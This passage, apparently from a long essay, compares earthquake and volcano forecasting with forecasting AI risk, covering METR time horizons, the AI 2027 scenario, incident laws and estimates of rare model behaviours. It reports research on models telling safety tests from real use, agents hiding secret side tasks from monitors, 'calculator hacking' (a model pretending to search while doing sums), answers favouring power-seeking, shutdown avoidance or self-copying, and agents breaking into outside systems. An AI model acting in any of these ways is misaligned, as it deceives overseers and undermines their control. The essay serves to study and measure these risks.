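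Respondents who expected such AI by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later. Epoch AI points out that people can agree about test scores and still disagree about what the scores mean. Ege Erdil, one of the Mechanize founders who criticised Yudkowsky and Soares, thinks high scores are a poor guide to real-world progress and has therefore argued that advanced AI is decades away.

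The tournament's next large set of questions will resolve in 2030, and one of them divides the two groups more sharply. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists, and experts gave 9%. If he does, the result will favour the experts by 9 to 1, but if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only about 1.1 to 1 (0.99/0.91).

### Extending a line

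Since extending the trend worked so well in the tournament, it is an obvious reference model for AI. The best-known trend comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, timed skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then gave the same tasks to AI models. They defined a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically take on tasks that the model completes half the time. If the horizon is h now and doubles every d months, then after t months:

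horizon = h × 2^(t/d)

METR originally estimated that models' time horizons doubled every seven months, and noted that progress might have sped up in 2024, though the evidence for this came from only six models. The faster rate turned out to be more accurate. *METR Time Horizons* describes a later update, in which the horizons of recent models doubled about every 3.5 months. At that rate, a one-hour horizon would grow to about 35 hours in a year and a half, compared with 6 hours at the original rate.

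Some people expected even faster growth. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) revisited an argument that horizons might reach eight hours by August 2025, which he had found reasonably compelling. They had not, and he concluded that progress was somewhat faster than in earlier years, with no very large jump.

METR then had trouble measuring the strongest models. Its *Progress Report* (2026) describes its expanded set of tasks as nearly saturated by February, and its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* later warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In the example above, METR could have reliably measured the 6-hour horizon but not the 35-hour one. A forecaster who correctly expected fast growth might therefore have had no reliable measurement to confirm the forecast.

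In November 2026, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that need judgement. For example, METR's staff asked models to design new tests of AI and found none of the designs useful.

The growth rate is also easier to score than the horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data with more realistic uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At one doubling every four months, a factor of 2.3 is nearly five months of progress. Equal multiples of the horizon may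 not be equally hard to achieve. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

A trend can also change suddenly. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a record of the company's pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of a text. The loss is the logarithmic score with its sign reversed, averaged over N pieces of text that the model has not seen:

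loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln(probability the model gave to the piece that came next)

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the results for 13 models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Someone extending the old line by nine months would have forecast a fall of less than 0.02, but the new rate gives about 0.12.

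OpenAI had not published the figures, and METR chose the date of the break by fitting lines to them afterwards, so this was not a prospective test. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that the speed-up could be four to ten times, depending on the fit. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement error, though Mowshowitz doubts it.

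The break in the trend of OpenAI's loss could become useful for forecasting if people commit to explanations of it now. One explanation is that AI may be speeding up AI research. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) offers a more ordinary one, that OpenAI had struggled with pretraining for two years and then applied the delayed improvements all at once. If gw is right, the loss should fall more slowly once OpenAI has used up the backlog, whereas the fast decline is more likely to continue if AI is driving it. Supporters of each explanation could put probabilities on OpenAI's loss at the end of 2027.

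### Marking AI 2027

Kokotajlo and his co-authors published *AI 2027* in April 2025. It describes, with dates, how AI companies might automate coding and then build superintelligence during 2027. Most of its statements have no probability attached.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project graded the first part of its own scenario. It compared the real rate of progress on each measurable quantity with the rate in the scenario, and estimated that overall progress was about 65% as fast as predicted. The project had predicted a score of 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, but the best model scored 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

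The overall figure depends a lot on how the authors combined the results. The average of the individual predictions is 75%, and the median is 84%. The authors prefer 65% because 7 of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which they consider less informative. That is a sensible reason, but they could have fixed the weights when they published the scenario.

One prediction has two scores because the graph the forecasters published contained an error. METR's 80% time horizon, the length of task an AI can complete four times out of five, grew at 1.04 times the rate in the forecasters' own model but only 0.66 times the rate on the graph. They disclosed the error, but under CSEP's rules the published version would have counted.

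The result also soon came into question. If progress had continued at 65% of the predicted pace, the rise to superintelligence would have come between late 2027 and mid-2029. According to FutureSearch, whose forecasters had expected slower progress from the start, the authors moved their forecasts towards its dates during 2025, and two of them moved back in early 2026. By November, Mowshowitz (2026) was arguing in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, based on METR's review of Anthropic, that the speed-up of AI research was several months ahead of the scenario.

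*AI 2027* deserves credit for making checkable claims, but it had no reference model. To show skill, its forecasts would have to beat a simple extension of the trends of early 2025. The same applies to the annual State of AI Report, which counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among its 69 past predictions. Because those predictions came without probabilities, nobody can tell whether 33 hits is a good result or the predictions were easy.

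### What the scores leave out

Before the tournament began, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) that feedback on existential risk is slow and good short-term substitutes for long-run outcomes are hard to find. Nearly all the AI forecasts scored so far are about ability or money. A takeover would also depend on what AI systems try to do and whether people can stop them.

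Test scores are an imperfect measure even of ability. METR's *Notes* lists a study in which software maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written code that passed SWE-bench Verified. Different measures can also give conflicting results. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) explains that reinforcement learning does not affect pretraining loss. In 2026, by contrast, the loss began to fall much faster, but two capability indices showed no matching change.

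The survey about 2025 tried to measure harm more directly by asking whether OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings. The median forecaster gave a 30% chance that the rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks would go from medium to high, and it did. But such a rating is the company's opinion of what its models could help people do, so it can rise without anyone being hurt. OpenAI also controlled which risks were rated, and when it dropped persuasion from its list in April 2025, the organisers had to cancel the question about it.

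Forecasts of how AI will behave in safety tests have a different weakness, which is that a forecaster could correctly predict a fall in bad behaviour during tests while bad behaviour outside them stays the same, if models can tell when they are being tested. METR's researchers compared 19 alignment tests with 36 capability tests and found that recent models are increasingly able to tell the two apart. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) also found, in the International AI Safety Report, that models had come to distinguish tests from real use more often.

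### Warnings that people heed

Closing the national park at Poás did not affect whether the volcano erupted, so anyone could still check a forecast of the eruption. AI developers, however, can prevent the event being forecast. Suppose a forecaster gives a new model a 20% chance of breaking into an outside system, and a rival says 1%. The developer responds to the warning by adding a safeguard, and no break-in happens. The rival then gets the better Brier score, 0.0001 against 0.04, even if 20% was the right estimate without the safeguard.

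Conditional forecasts partly solve this. The forecaster gives one probability for each thing the developer might do:

- 20% if the developer releases the model unchanged;
- 2% if it first adds a specified safeguard.

The organisers then score only the probability for what the developer did. If the developer adds the safeguard, they score the 2% and ignore the 20%. This is fair to the forecaster, but if developers always heed the forecaster's warnings, the higher probabilities will never be tested.

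Developers also don't choose at random which warnings to act on. Suppose that, without a safeguard, 50 models each have a 30% chance of a break-in and another 50 each have a 10% chance. Outsiders can't tell them apart, so a good forecaster says 20% for every model. The developer's staff know more and add the safeguard to 40 of the riskier models and 10 of the others. Among the 50 models they release unchanged, the expected number of break-ins is (10 × 0.3) + (40 × 0.1) = 7, or 14%. The forecaster will seem to have exaggerated the risk, although 20% was the right forecast for a model picked at random from all 100.

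When the possible harm is small and staff are unsure whether an extra safeguard is necessary, a developer could avoid this bias by choosing at random which models get it. Nobody should do that with a model that might be able to take over, so forecasts that assume no safeguards will mostly remain untested for the most dangerous models.

### Could incident laws supply a catalogue?

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large AI developers to report critical safety incidents. The deadline is 15 days in California, where the law has applied since January 2026, and 72 hours in New York, where it takes effect in January 2027 (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). In principle, these reports could serve as an official record for scoring forecasts, as the earthquake catalogue does for CSEP.

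The main obstacle is the high threshold for reporting incidents, which excluded even the Hugging Face break-in. If California's catalogue had covered only earthquakes of magnitude 7 and above, the 11-year experiment would have had one earthquake to score instead of 597. A record of only the worst AI incidents would be valuable, but it might be empty in most years.

Developers also voluntarily report some smaller incidents. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) links to an OpenAI report on a July 2026 breach of the company's own research systems, which happened during the same kind of hacking test that led to the Hugging Face incident. Such reports contain the details that scorers need, but a company that publishes them will look less safe than one that doesn't.

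Legislators could turn the laws into a source of outcome data by requiring developers to report every case of an AI agent entering a system without permission, even if no one is harmed. They could keep the public deadlines for serious cases and let an independent body keep the rest confidential. That body would publish the counts and the amount of agent activity they came from. Reported incidents would probably jump when the new requirement began, so forecasters should not compare the first year's total with earlier ones.

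### Five questions for a first test

A small experiment could begin before any law changes if a few developers agreed to take part. They would spend 2027 building a register of incidents. Forecasters would submit their forecasts for 2028 by 31 December 2027. Each forecast would be about a step that would make losing control of AI more likely.

| Question | Data source | Window | Reference model | Scoring rule |
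|---|---|---|---|---|
| How long is the longest 80% time horizon of any public model? | METR's published estimates | Models released by 31 December 2028 | Longest horizon at the end of 2027, doubling every four months | Logarithmic, over ranges that include "too long to measure" |
| Can each developer's newest model tell safety tests from ordinary tasks more than 90% of the time? | An outside evaluator, using unpublished tests | Each quarter of 2028 | The share of models that could in 2027 | Brier |
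| How often does a monitoring system miss an agent's secret side task? | The same evaluator, using a fixed set of trials | Each quarter of 2028 | The same miss rate as in the last quarter of 2027 | Logarithmic, over ten ranges |
| How many times do each developer's agents enter outside systems without permission? | The register | All of 2028 | The 2027 rate per agent, times the number of agents in 2028 | Logarithmic, over every possible count |
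| Do staff stop the agents within 24 hours of the first alert? | The register and the developer's logs | Every break-in in 2028 with an alert | The share they stopped in time in 2027 | Brier, averaged over the break-ins |

The third question builds on METR's experiments in which agents try to complete a hidden task alongside their assigned one while another model watches for the hidden task. For the question about break-ins, forecasters would give two sets of probabilities for each developer, one assuming that a monitor checks every action before the agent takes it and one assuming that it doesn't. The organisers would score the set whose assumption turned out to be true.

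One year of results probably won't settle much. Suppose one forecaster expects 10 break-ins, another expects 20, and 20 happen. If break-ins were independent, that result would be about 48 times as probable under the second forecast as under the first. But if clustering raised the forecasts' standard deviations to about 6 and 11, it would be only about 2.5 times as probable. Including several developers would make the test more informative, as long as their models don't all share the same flaws.

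The organisers should also ask every forecaster for a probability of AI takeover before the year begins, and recruit people with both high and low estimates. They could then compare the two groups' answers straight away and, if the groups agreed on all five questions, replace some before the deadline, because no result could favour one group over the other. The dispute between Barak and Kokotajlo suggests a replacement question about whether a developer will catch an AI trying to seize its data centre before any AI is able to take over.

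Scored forecasts can already be used to test claims about AI's abilities, and they could be used for claims about AI incidents once there is a register of them. They do not yet help to test claims about AI takeover, because the forecasters who were more accurate about the near future were neither more nor less worried about the long term. That could change if people who think takeover is likely and people who think it is unlikely committed to different forecasts about the steps leading up to it.

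## Evidence from smaller events and similar systems

The questions proposed for 2028 cover break-ins and other steps towards losing control of AI, but somebody would still have to argue from those steps to a takeover. Earth scientists make a similar inference when they use small earthquakes to estimate the rate of large ones, or eruptions at one volcano to forecast eruptions at another. Both methods assume that the events are alike in the ways that matter. Large earthquakes and eruptions eventually happen, so earth scientists have been able to find out where that assumption fails.

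### From magnitude 5 to magnitude 9

The number of earthquakes in a region falls very regularly as their size increases. The Gutenberg–Richter relation describes the pattern:

log₁₀ N = a − bM

N is the number of earthquakes of magnitude M or more in a given region and period. The constant a depends on how active the region is, and b on how quickly the numbers fall as magnitude rises. In most places b is close to 1, which gives the tenfold drop per magnitude that the California models used. If a region has 100 earthquakes of magnitude 5 or more per decade, then a is 7, and:

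magnitude 7 or more: log₁₀ N = 7 − 7 = 0, or one per decade

magnitude 9 or more: log₁₀ N = 7 − 9 = −2, or one per thousand years

Ten years of ordinary records can therefore give a rate for an earthquake of a size that nobody in the region has experienced. But the effect of a small error in b grows with the gap between the recorded magnitudes and the one being estimated. With the same 100 earthquakes, a b of 0.85 would imply a magnitude 9 about every 250 years, and a b of 1.1 would imply one about every 2,500 years.

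The straight line has some basis in physics. Rundle and colleagues describe how rock breaks in similar ways at every scale, from cracks within grains to faults thousands of kilometres long. However, the line cannot continue forever. Earthquakes one magnitude higher each release about 32 times as much energy but are only a tenth as common, so together they release about three times as much. The movement of the Earth's plates supplies a limited amount of energy, so there must be a largest possible earthquake. Its size cannot be worked out from the relation, so the magnitude 9 estimate is valid only if the region has a fault that can produce an earthquake that large.

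A short record without a rare event is weak evidence that the event can't happen. If magnitude 9 earthquakes strike a region once in a thousand years on average, a century of measurements has about a 90% chance of containing none. A century without one is therefore only 1.1 times as probable if the region can't produce such earthquakes as it is if the region produces them at that rate.

Before the magnitude 9 Tohoku earthquake of March 2011, Japan's official assessment allowed for earthquakes of up to about magnitude 8 on the stretch of plate boundary off the north-eastern coast that ruptured. The earthquake released about 30 times as much energy as a magnitude 8, and about 18,000 people died, most of them in the tsunami. Extrapolating from the frequency of smaller earthquakes would have allowed for an occasional magnitude 9, so the error lay mainly in the assumed maximum. Geologists had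 also found sand that a tsunami in 869 had carried far inland, but officials had not yet revised the assessment to account for it.

The Wenchuan earthquake of May 2008, which killed nearly 70,000 people in south-western China, exposed a different weakness in forecasting models, which can underestimate the chance of extreme months. *Design and Implementation of a 25-Yr Pseudoprospective Earthquake Forecasting Experiment in China* reports simulations of each month from 2000 to 2023 in the region, run 100,000 times per month with two versions of the ETAS aftershock model. In May 2008, there were more real earthquakes than in any of the simulations, both above magnitude 3 and above magnitude 5. If the models were right, the real count should exceed all 100,000 simulations in about one month in 100,000. For earthquakes of magnitude 3 and above, this happened in about 1.2% of the 288 months.

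The researchers could give May 2008 a nonzero probability only by extending the simulated distribution beyond its highest value. For magnitude 3 and above, the simpler model's probability ranged from about 10⁻¹⁹ to 10⁻¹², depending on how much of the distribution they used for the fit. Neither number is a reliable estimate of the real odds, because both are far smaller than the chance that the model is wrong. Ord and colleagues described this problem.

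The models assumed a steady background rate, which leaves out the slow build-up of stress on particular faults. They were also fitted to records that began in 1970 and contained no earthquake like Wenchuan. Running more simulations of the same models would not have fixed either problem.

### Rocks that have not fallen

Researchers can check an extrapolation by looking for traces of what happened before records began. In parts of the western United States, boulders balance on bases so narrow that strong shaking would topple them. Researchers use a boulder's shape to estimate how much shaking it could withstand, and the isotopes that cosmic rays create in exposed rock to estimate how long it has been standing. A boulder that has stood for thousands of years puts an upper limit on how strong the shaking there has been in that time.

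Suppose a hazard model implies that shaking strong enough to topple a certain boulder happens once every 2,000 years on average, and the boulder has been balanced for 10,000 years. If such shaking occurs at random, the chance that the boulder would still be standing is:

e^(−10,000/2,000) = e⁻⁵ ≈ 0.7%

That is strong evidence that the model overestimates the shaking, or that the estimate of the boulder's strength or age is wrong. It is also one of the few tests that can show that a forecast is too high without waiting thousands of years.

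But researchers can only study the boulders that are still standing. If 300 sites, far enough apart to shake independently, each began with one such boulder, about two would survive even if the hazard model were right. Someone who searched all 300 sites and measured those two boulders would wrongly conclude that the model was too pessimistic. A fair test needs either an estimate of how many boulders there were to begin with, or a site chosen for a reason unrelated to its boulders, such as a planned power station.

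Long records can also show that a fault's behavior changes over time. Rundle and colleagues describe geological records, some covering thousands of years, in which large earthquakes come in clusters separated by long quiet periods. They explain this with an urn containing balls marked "earthquake" and "no earthquake". They add an earthquake ball after each draw without an earthquake and remove several after each earthquake. Some earthquake balls may remain after an earthquake, so the chance of the next one depends on several previous cycles. In simulations of this kind, a stretch as long as a typical geological record can look regular, random or clustered. A forecaster who has only that stretch cannot easily tell whether a cluster has ended, which can affect the forecast more than the choice of statistical model does.

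### Twenty-four volcanoes in place of one

Most volcanoes erupt too seldom for anyone to learn their warning signs from their history alone. In *Ergodic seismic precursors and transfer learning for short term eruption forecasting*, Ardid, Dempsey and colleagues (2025) collected 73 years of seismic data covering 41 eruptions at 24 volcanoes. Eleven of the volcanoes had only one recorded eruption, and only three had more than three.

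The researchers wanted to know whether warning signs learned at some volcanoes would work at another. For each volcano, they took the data from one seismic station and removed the sharp signals of earthquakes. They divided the rest into 48-hour windows and calculated more than 700 features of each, such as its average strength, its trend and how regularly it oscillated. They used a statistical test to select the features that differed in the two days before eruptions, then trained up to 200 decision trees to recognise those windows. The model's output is the share of trees that classified a window as preceding an eruption. It runs from 0 to 1 but is not a probability.

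Ardid and colleagues withheld each volcano in turn, trained the model on the others and tested it on the withheld one. They measured discrimination, the chance that the model gives a higher output to a window just before an eruption than to an ordinary one. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model would score 1. They compared the model with a simple rule based on the strength of the shaking, and tuned the rule with hindsight to make it harder to beat.

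| Volcanoes tested | Trained on other volcanoes | Trained on the same volcano | Strength of shaking alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 24 | 0.80 | – | 0.58 |
| Nine with magma-driven eruptions | 0.81 | – | 0.50 |
| Six with steam-driven eruptions | 0.80 | – | 0.74 |
| Whakaari | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| Bezymianny | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| Copahue | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.76 |

At the three volcanoes with enough eruptions for their own models, evidence from other volcanoes worked about as well as local evidence. The training excluded Whakaari's data, but researchers had used that volcano in earlier studies to choose the type of model and check the length of the windows, so it is a slightly favorable test.

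Ardid and colleagues attribute the success to ergodicity. A group of systems is ergodic if watching many of them for a short time gives the same statistics as watching one of them for a long time. For example, a hundred people who each toss a coin once will get about as many heads as one person who tosses a coin a hundred times, if the coins are alike. If volcanoes were fully ergodic, 73 years of data from 24 of them would be as good as 73 years of data, including dozens of eruptions, from the one that threatens a town.

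The results support the weaker claim that many volcanoes share some warning signs. Models trained on only one or two volcanoes scored between about 0.35 and 0.65 on the rest, so they were sometimes worse than guessing. Scores rose as Ardid and colleagues added volcanoes, and levelled off at around 0.8 with about a dozen. If all the volcanoes were alike and the model only lacked data, scores should have kept rising for longer. Either the remaining differences between volcanoes matter, or two days of shaking at one station do not contain enough information.

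Some of the failures suggest that differences between volcanoes matter. At Copahue, on the border of Chile and Argentina, the pooled model's output stayed high between eruptions weeks apart, while the local model's did not. Ardid and colleagues suspect that the eruptions elsewhere were mostly larger than Copahue's, so the pooled model had learned the wrong scale. At Eyjafjallajökull in Iceland, the output was ambiguous before the first lava fissure opened in 2010 but improved for the explosions that followed. The training set contained explosive eruptions but no quiet outpourings of lava. The model completely missed the 2011 eruption of Cordón Caulle in Chile, but the data there began only 20 days before the eruption and came from a station 10 km away.

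A discrimination of 0.8 also has limited practical use. With a typical pattern of errors, a threshold that flags 72% of the two-day windows before eruptions would also flag about 28% of the other windows. The windows before the 41 eruptions make up only about 0.3% of the 73 years, so a flag would raise the probability of an eruption from 0.3% to about 0.8%. That increase may justify minor precautions, but not evacuating a city. The model also doesn't predict how large an eruption will be.

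### Rare answers from language models

AI developers have a similar small-sample problem, because they may test a model on a few thousand requests before releasing it to people who will make billions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, looked for an equivalent of the Gutenberg–Richter line.

A model's answers vary at random, so a request that it refuses nearly every time may still have a small chance of getting a harmful answer. Jones and colleagues measured this chance for each request in a test set and looked at the highest ones, since these contribute most of the risk. If p is the highest chance that a developer should expect among n requests, they found that it often follows a simple rule:

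−ln p = C × n^(−k)

The constants C and k are estimated from the ten riskiest requests in the test set. Under this rule, −ln p shrinks by the same factor with every tenfold increase in requests. For example, suppose −ln p is 12 for 100 requests and 9 for 1,000, a factor of 0.75. It should then be 6.75 for 10,000 and about 5.1 for 100,000. The worst of 1,000 requests would get a harmful answer about once in 8,000 tries, and the worst of 100,000 about once in 160.

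To check such forecasts, Jones and colleagues had one model write 100,000 requests for information about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used at most 1,000 of these to forecast what would happen with up to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 requests to forecast for 90,000. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the requests instead of a line to the riskiest ones, underestimated the danger in 72% of cases, compared with 34% for theirs. But the average error of their forecasts was a factor of about 50, so some misses must have been very large.

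They also tested behaviour closer to concerns about AI takeover. They wrote 100,000 sets of background instructions, such as telling the model to act as a health assistant, and asked the model multiple-choice questions in which one option meant seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. The forecasts of the highest chance of a bad choice were off by 5 percentage points on average. The average error was 14 points when no instructions in the test set had made the bad choice more likely than not, which is when a developer most needs a forecast. Choosing an answer to a multiple-choice question is also very different from acting on it.

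More recent work has reduced the number of tries needed to measure small probabilities. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave five fairly small public models 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B, a model from Meta, gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests when asked once, but to 74% at least once in 10,000 tries. To avoid so many tries, they altered a model's internal activity to make harmful answers more likely, then corrected for the change. Suppose the altered model gives 100 harmful answers in 500 tries, and each of those answers is 2,000 times less likely from the original model. The estimate for the original is then (100/500)/2,000, or one in 10,000.

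However, Angell and colleagues also found that harmless-looking changes in wording could change the probability by several orders of magnitude. An accurate estimate for one request may therefore be a poor guide to the probability for another request with the same meaning.

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimate the probability of a rare event by splitting it into stages. They find the worst tenth of a model's responses, search among similar prompts for the worst tenth of those, and so on. If 30% of the responses are extreme after three steps, the probability of an extreme response is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3, or 3 in 10,000. They applied this to excessively long and repetitive answers, and needed as few as 200 tries. But their prompts came from an artificial distribution, and the probabilities varied substantially when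 they changed it. They warn that the figures are for comparing models and do not estimate how often users will see the behaviour.

Like the Chinese earthquake models, all these methods can fail if the future includes something that the sample did not. Jones and colleagues drew their test and "deployment" requests from the same source, but real attackers change their approach when it fails, and people find new uses for a more capable model.

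These methods also differ from the Gutenberg–Richter relation in what they extrapolate. Seismologists extrapolate from small earthquakes to large ones, while Jones and colleagues extrapolate from a few requests to many, and the harmful answers they forecast are no worse than the ones they started with. To extrapolate to more serious events, researchers would need a scale of severity and evidence that the same relationship between frequency and severity holds across it. If AI incidents costing over $1 million were ten times as common as those costing over $10 million, it might be reasonable to guess at the rate above $100 million. It would be much less reasonable to extend the relationship to a takeover because, unlike a fault, an AI planning one would have a reason to avoid smaller incidents that might expose it.

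### Pooling across generations

A volcano changes little between eruptions, but developers replace their AI models every few months. A large part of the problem is therefore working out whether evidence about one model applies to the next. OpenAI has tested this with data from real use.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took people's conversations with an older ChatGPT model, removed the model's last reply from each and had a new model write a replacement. They used an automated grader to measure how often the new replies broke the rules, and used that rate to forecast how often the new model would break them after release. Models identified these conversations as tests about as rarely as they did real ones. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

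For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their forecasts for 20 kinds of bad behaviour before looking at the results, although they had updated the method after the model's release. They compared the forecasts with a baseline that assumed each behaviour's rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The new method was more accurate than the baseline in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was no better. It was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9.

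This is fairly good evidence for pooling closely related models. A forecast of "same as last time" would not be so hard to beat if each new model behaved in a completely new way. For the typical category, the rate varied more from week to week within one model's release than from one model to the next. But the largest changes, which matter most for safety, came between models.

The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model used its web browser to do sums while pretending to search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They traced most of their larger errors to generating the new replies under conditions that differed from real use. They suspect the main cause was a different procedure for sampling the model's replies, which they have since corrected. They estimate that the largest error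 would have been a factor of about 2.5 if the conditions had matched perfectly. Even so, replaying old conversations through GPT-5.1 would have revealed calculator hacking before release, which extending past rates could not have done because the behavior first appeared with that model.

The method also became less accurate with less similar data. Its average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44 when the researchers used public conversations from 2023 and 2024. The researchers say their results are not evidence that the method would still work after a sudden change in what models can do.

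Pooling data from similar systems matters most when no failures have happened yet. If n independent trials produce no failures, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. Suppose four generations of a model each complete a million tasks without escaping from their test environment. If all four have the same escape rate, the limit is about 3 in 4 million. If the newest has a different rate, only its own million tasks count, and its limit is about 3 in a million. This fourfold difference matters less than the possibility that the next generation has a new ability that makes the old record irrelevant.

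Developers could test how far pooling works by copying the volcano study. They would fit a forecast of escapes or cheating to the models of all companies but one, then test it on the models of the company left out. They would also repeat this by generation, always forecasting the newest models from older ones. There are only a handful of leading developers, fewer than the dozen volcanoes that Ardid and colleagues needed, and their models learn from much of the same text. A forecast might therefore transfer well between today's companies and still fail on a new kind of system.

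### Survival as evidence

*Anthropic shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that the historical record leads people to underestimate how often disasters that would end humanity occur. If a disaster had wiped out life on Earth, no one would be here to record it, so people could only have observed a history of survival. The paper therefore rejects the argument, which people sometimes make, that such disasters must be rare because humanity has survived every previous danger.

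In their example, a supervolcano has a 50% chance of erupting in each period, and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving each eruption. Write P for the first probability and Q for the second. In a history that humanity has survived, the expected share of periods with an eruption is:

PQ / (1 − P + PQ) = 0.05/0.55 = 1/11

The true rate is 5.5 times as high. Histories with more eruptions usually ended in extinction, so nobody is left to count them.

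The philosopher Teruji Thomas accepts the arithmetic but rejects the conclusion. Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that survival is itself evidence that eruptions are rare, and that this cancels the bias. Suppose the survivors look back over 11 periods and find one eruption. They can compare an eruption rate of 1/2 with a rate of 1/11:

| Observation | Probability if the rate is 1/2 | Probability if the rate is 1/11 | Which rate it favours |
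|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity survived all 11 periods | 0.14% | 39% | 1/11, by about 280 to 1 |
| There was exactly one eruption, given survival | 39% | 9.9% | 1/2, by about 3.9 to 1 |
| Both together | 0.054% | 3.9% | 1/11, by about 72 to 1 |

Based on both rows, the best estimate of the rate is the observed one, 1/11. Anyone who considers only the second row will think this is too low.

Defenders of the anthropic shadow can reply that survivors were bound to find that they had survived. Thomas answers by imagining a Martian who has watched the Earth throughout and would have seen any extinction. The Martian should clearly count the Earth's survival as evidence about the risk. A human with the same records has the same relevant knowledge, except about which of the two they are, and Thomas sees no reason why that difference should change the estimate. He expects some philosophers to disagree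 about a related step because they think people should take account of how many observers each hypothesis implies.

It also matters how the survivors came to be studied. If a researcher seeks out ten centenarians who eat a Mediterranean diet, it is no evidence for the diet that none of them has died of a heart attack. This is like picking out the boulders that are still standing. If the researcher had instead picked ten children at random and all of them had reached 100, that would be excellent evidence. Thomas's argument is the stronger one for a single planet with a known history, because nobody chose the Earth from a list of survivors.

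Thomas's conclusion is useful for estimating natural risks. Humans have existed for about 200,000 years. If the natural risk of extinction had been 7 in 100,000 each year, the chance of surviving that long would have been about one in a million, so the risk is very probably lower. Thomas argues that this holds even if a species needs most of that time to develop science and ask about its own risk of extinction.

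But almost none of those years involved AI. Four years have passed since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Even if the risk of takeover had been 50% a year, the chance of getting through all four would have been 6%, so a test at the usual 5% level could not reject even that figure. And if AI systems could not yet cause a loss of control, as Bengio and colleagues judged, both optimists and pessimists could have expected nothing to happen. The years without a takeover are evidence against predictions that one would have happened by now, but they provide very little evidence about more capable systems.

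Extrapolating from smaller events and pooling data from similar systems can work for AI failures that already happen at a measurable rate, as long as the next model and its users are much like the last. Developers could use these methods now to forecast harmful answers, cheating and perhaps escapes. Neither method can yet estimate the rate of AI takeover, because nobody has shown that takeover follows the same relationship between size and frequency as smaller failures, and the data so far come from models that were not capable of takeover.

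## Laboratory experiments on faults and on AI models

Researchers who have too few events to study can sometimes produce their own. Geophysicists shear small samples until they slip, and AI researchers put models in invented situations where they could gain by misbehaving. Such experiments can show that an event is possible, and researchers can look for its causes by changing one condition at a time. But to estimate how often it happens outside the laboratory, they need evidence that the real system behaves like the experimental one, which has been hard to get for earthquakes.

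### Earthquakes on a bench

A laboratory fault can be a block between two layers of gouge, the crushed material inside a fault. A machine pushes the block at a steady speed. Friction resists the push, and stress builds until the layers give way and the block lurches forward. This cycle can repeat hundreds of times in one experiment.

Rouet-Leduc, Hulbert and colleagues (2017), in *Machine Learning Predicts Laboratory Earthquakes*, tried to predict each slip from the sound of the gouge, which was made of glass beads. Researchers already knew that the beads give off bursts of sound. *Predicting laboratory earthquakes with machine learning* (2020) describes these bursts as coming faster and faster before a slip. Rouet-Leduc and colleagues cut the recording into short windows and calculated about 100 statistics for each, such as how much the loudness varied. They trained a set of decision trees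 on these statistics to estimate the time left until the next slip. Each estimate used only the current window, so it couldn't be based on counting the time since the last slip.

The researchers tested the trees on slips that they had left out of the training, and measured accuracy with R²:

R² = 1 − Σ(actual − predicted)² / Σ(actual − average)²

A perfect model has an R² of 1, and one that always predicts the average has an R² of 0. The trees scored 0.89. A rule based only on the regular spacing of the slips, the method Bakun and Lindh used for their Parkfield prediction, scored 0.3. If every cycle were the same length, an R² of 0.89 would mean a typical error of about a tenth of a cycle.

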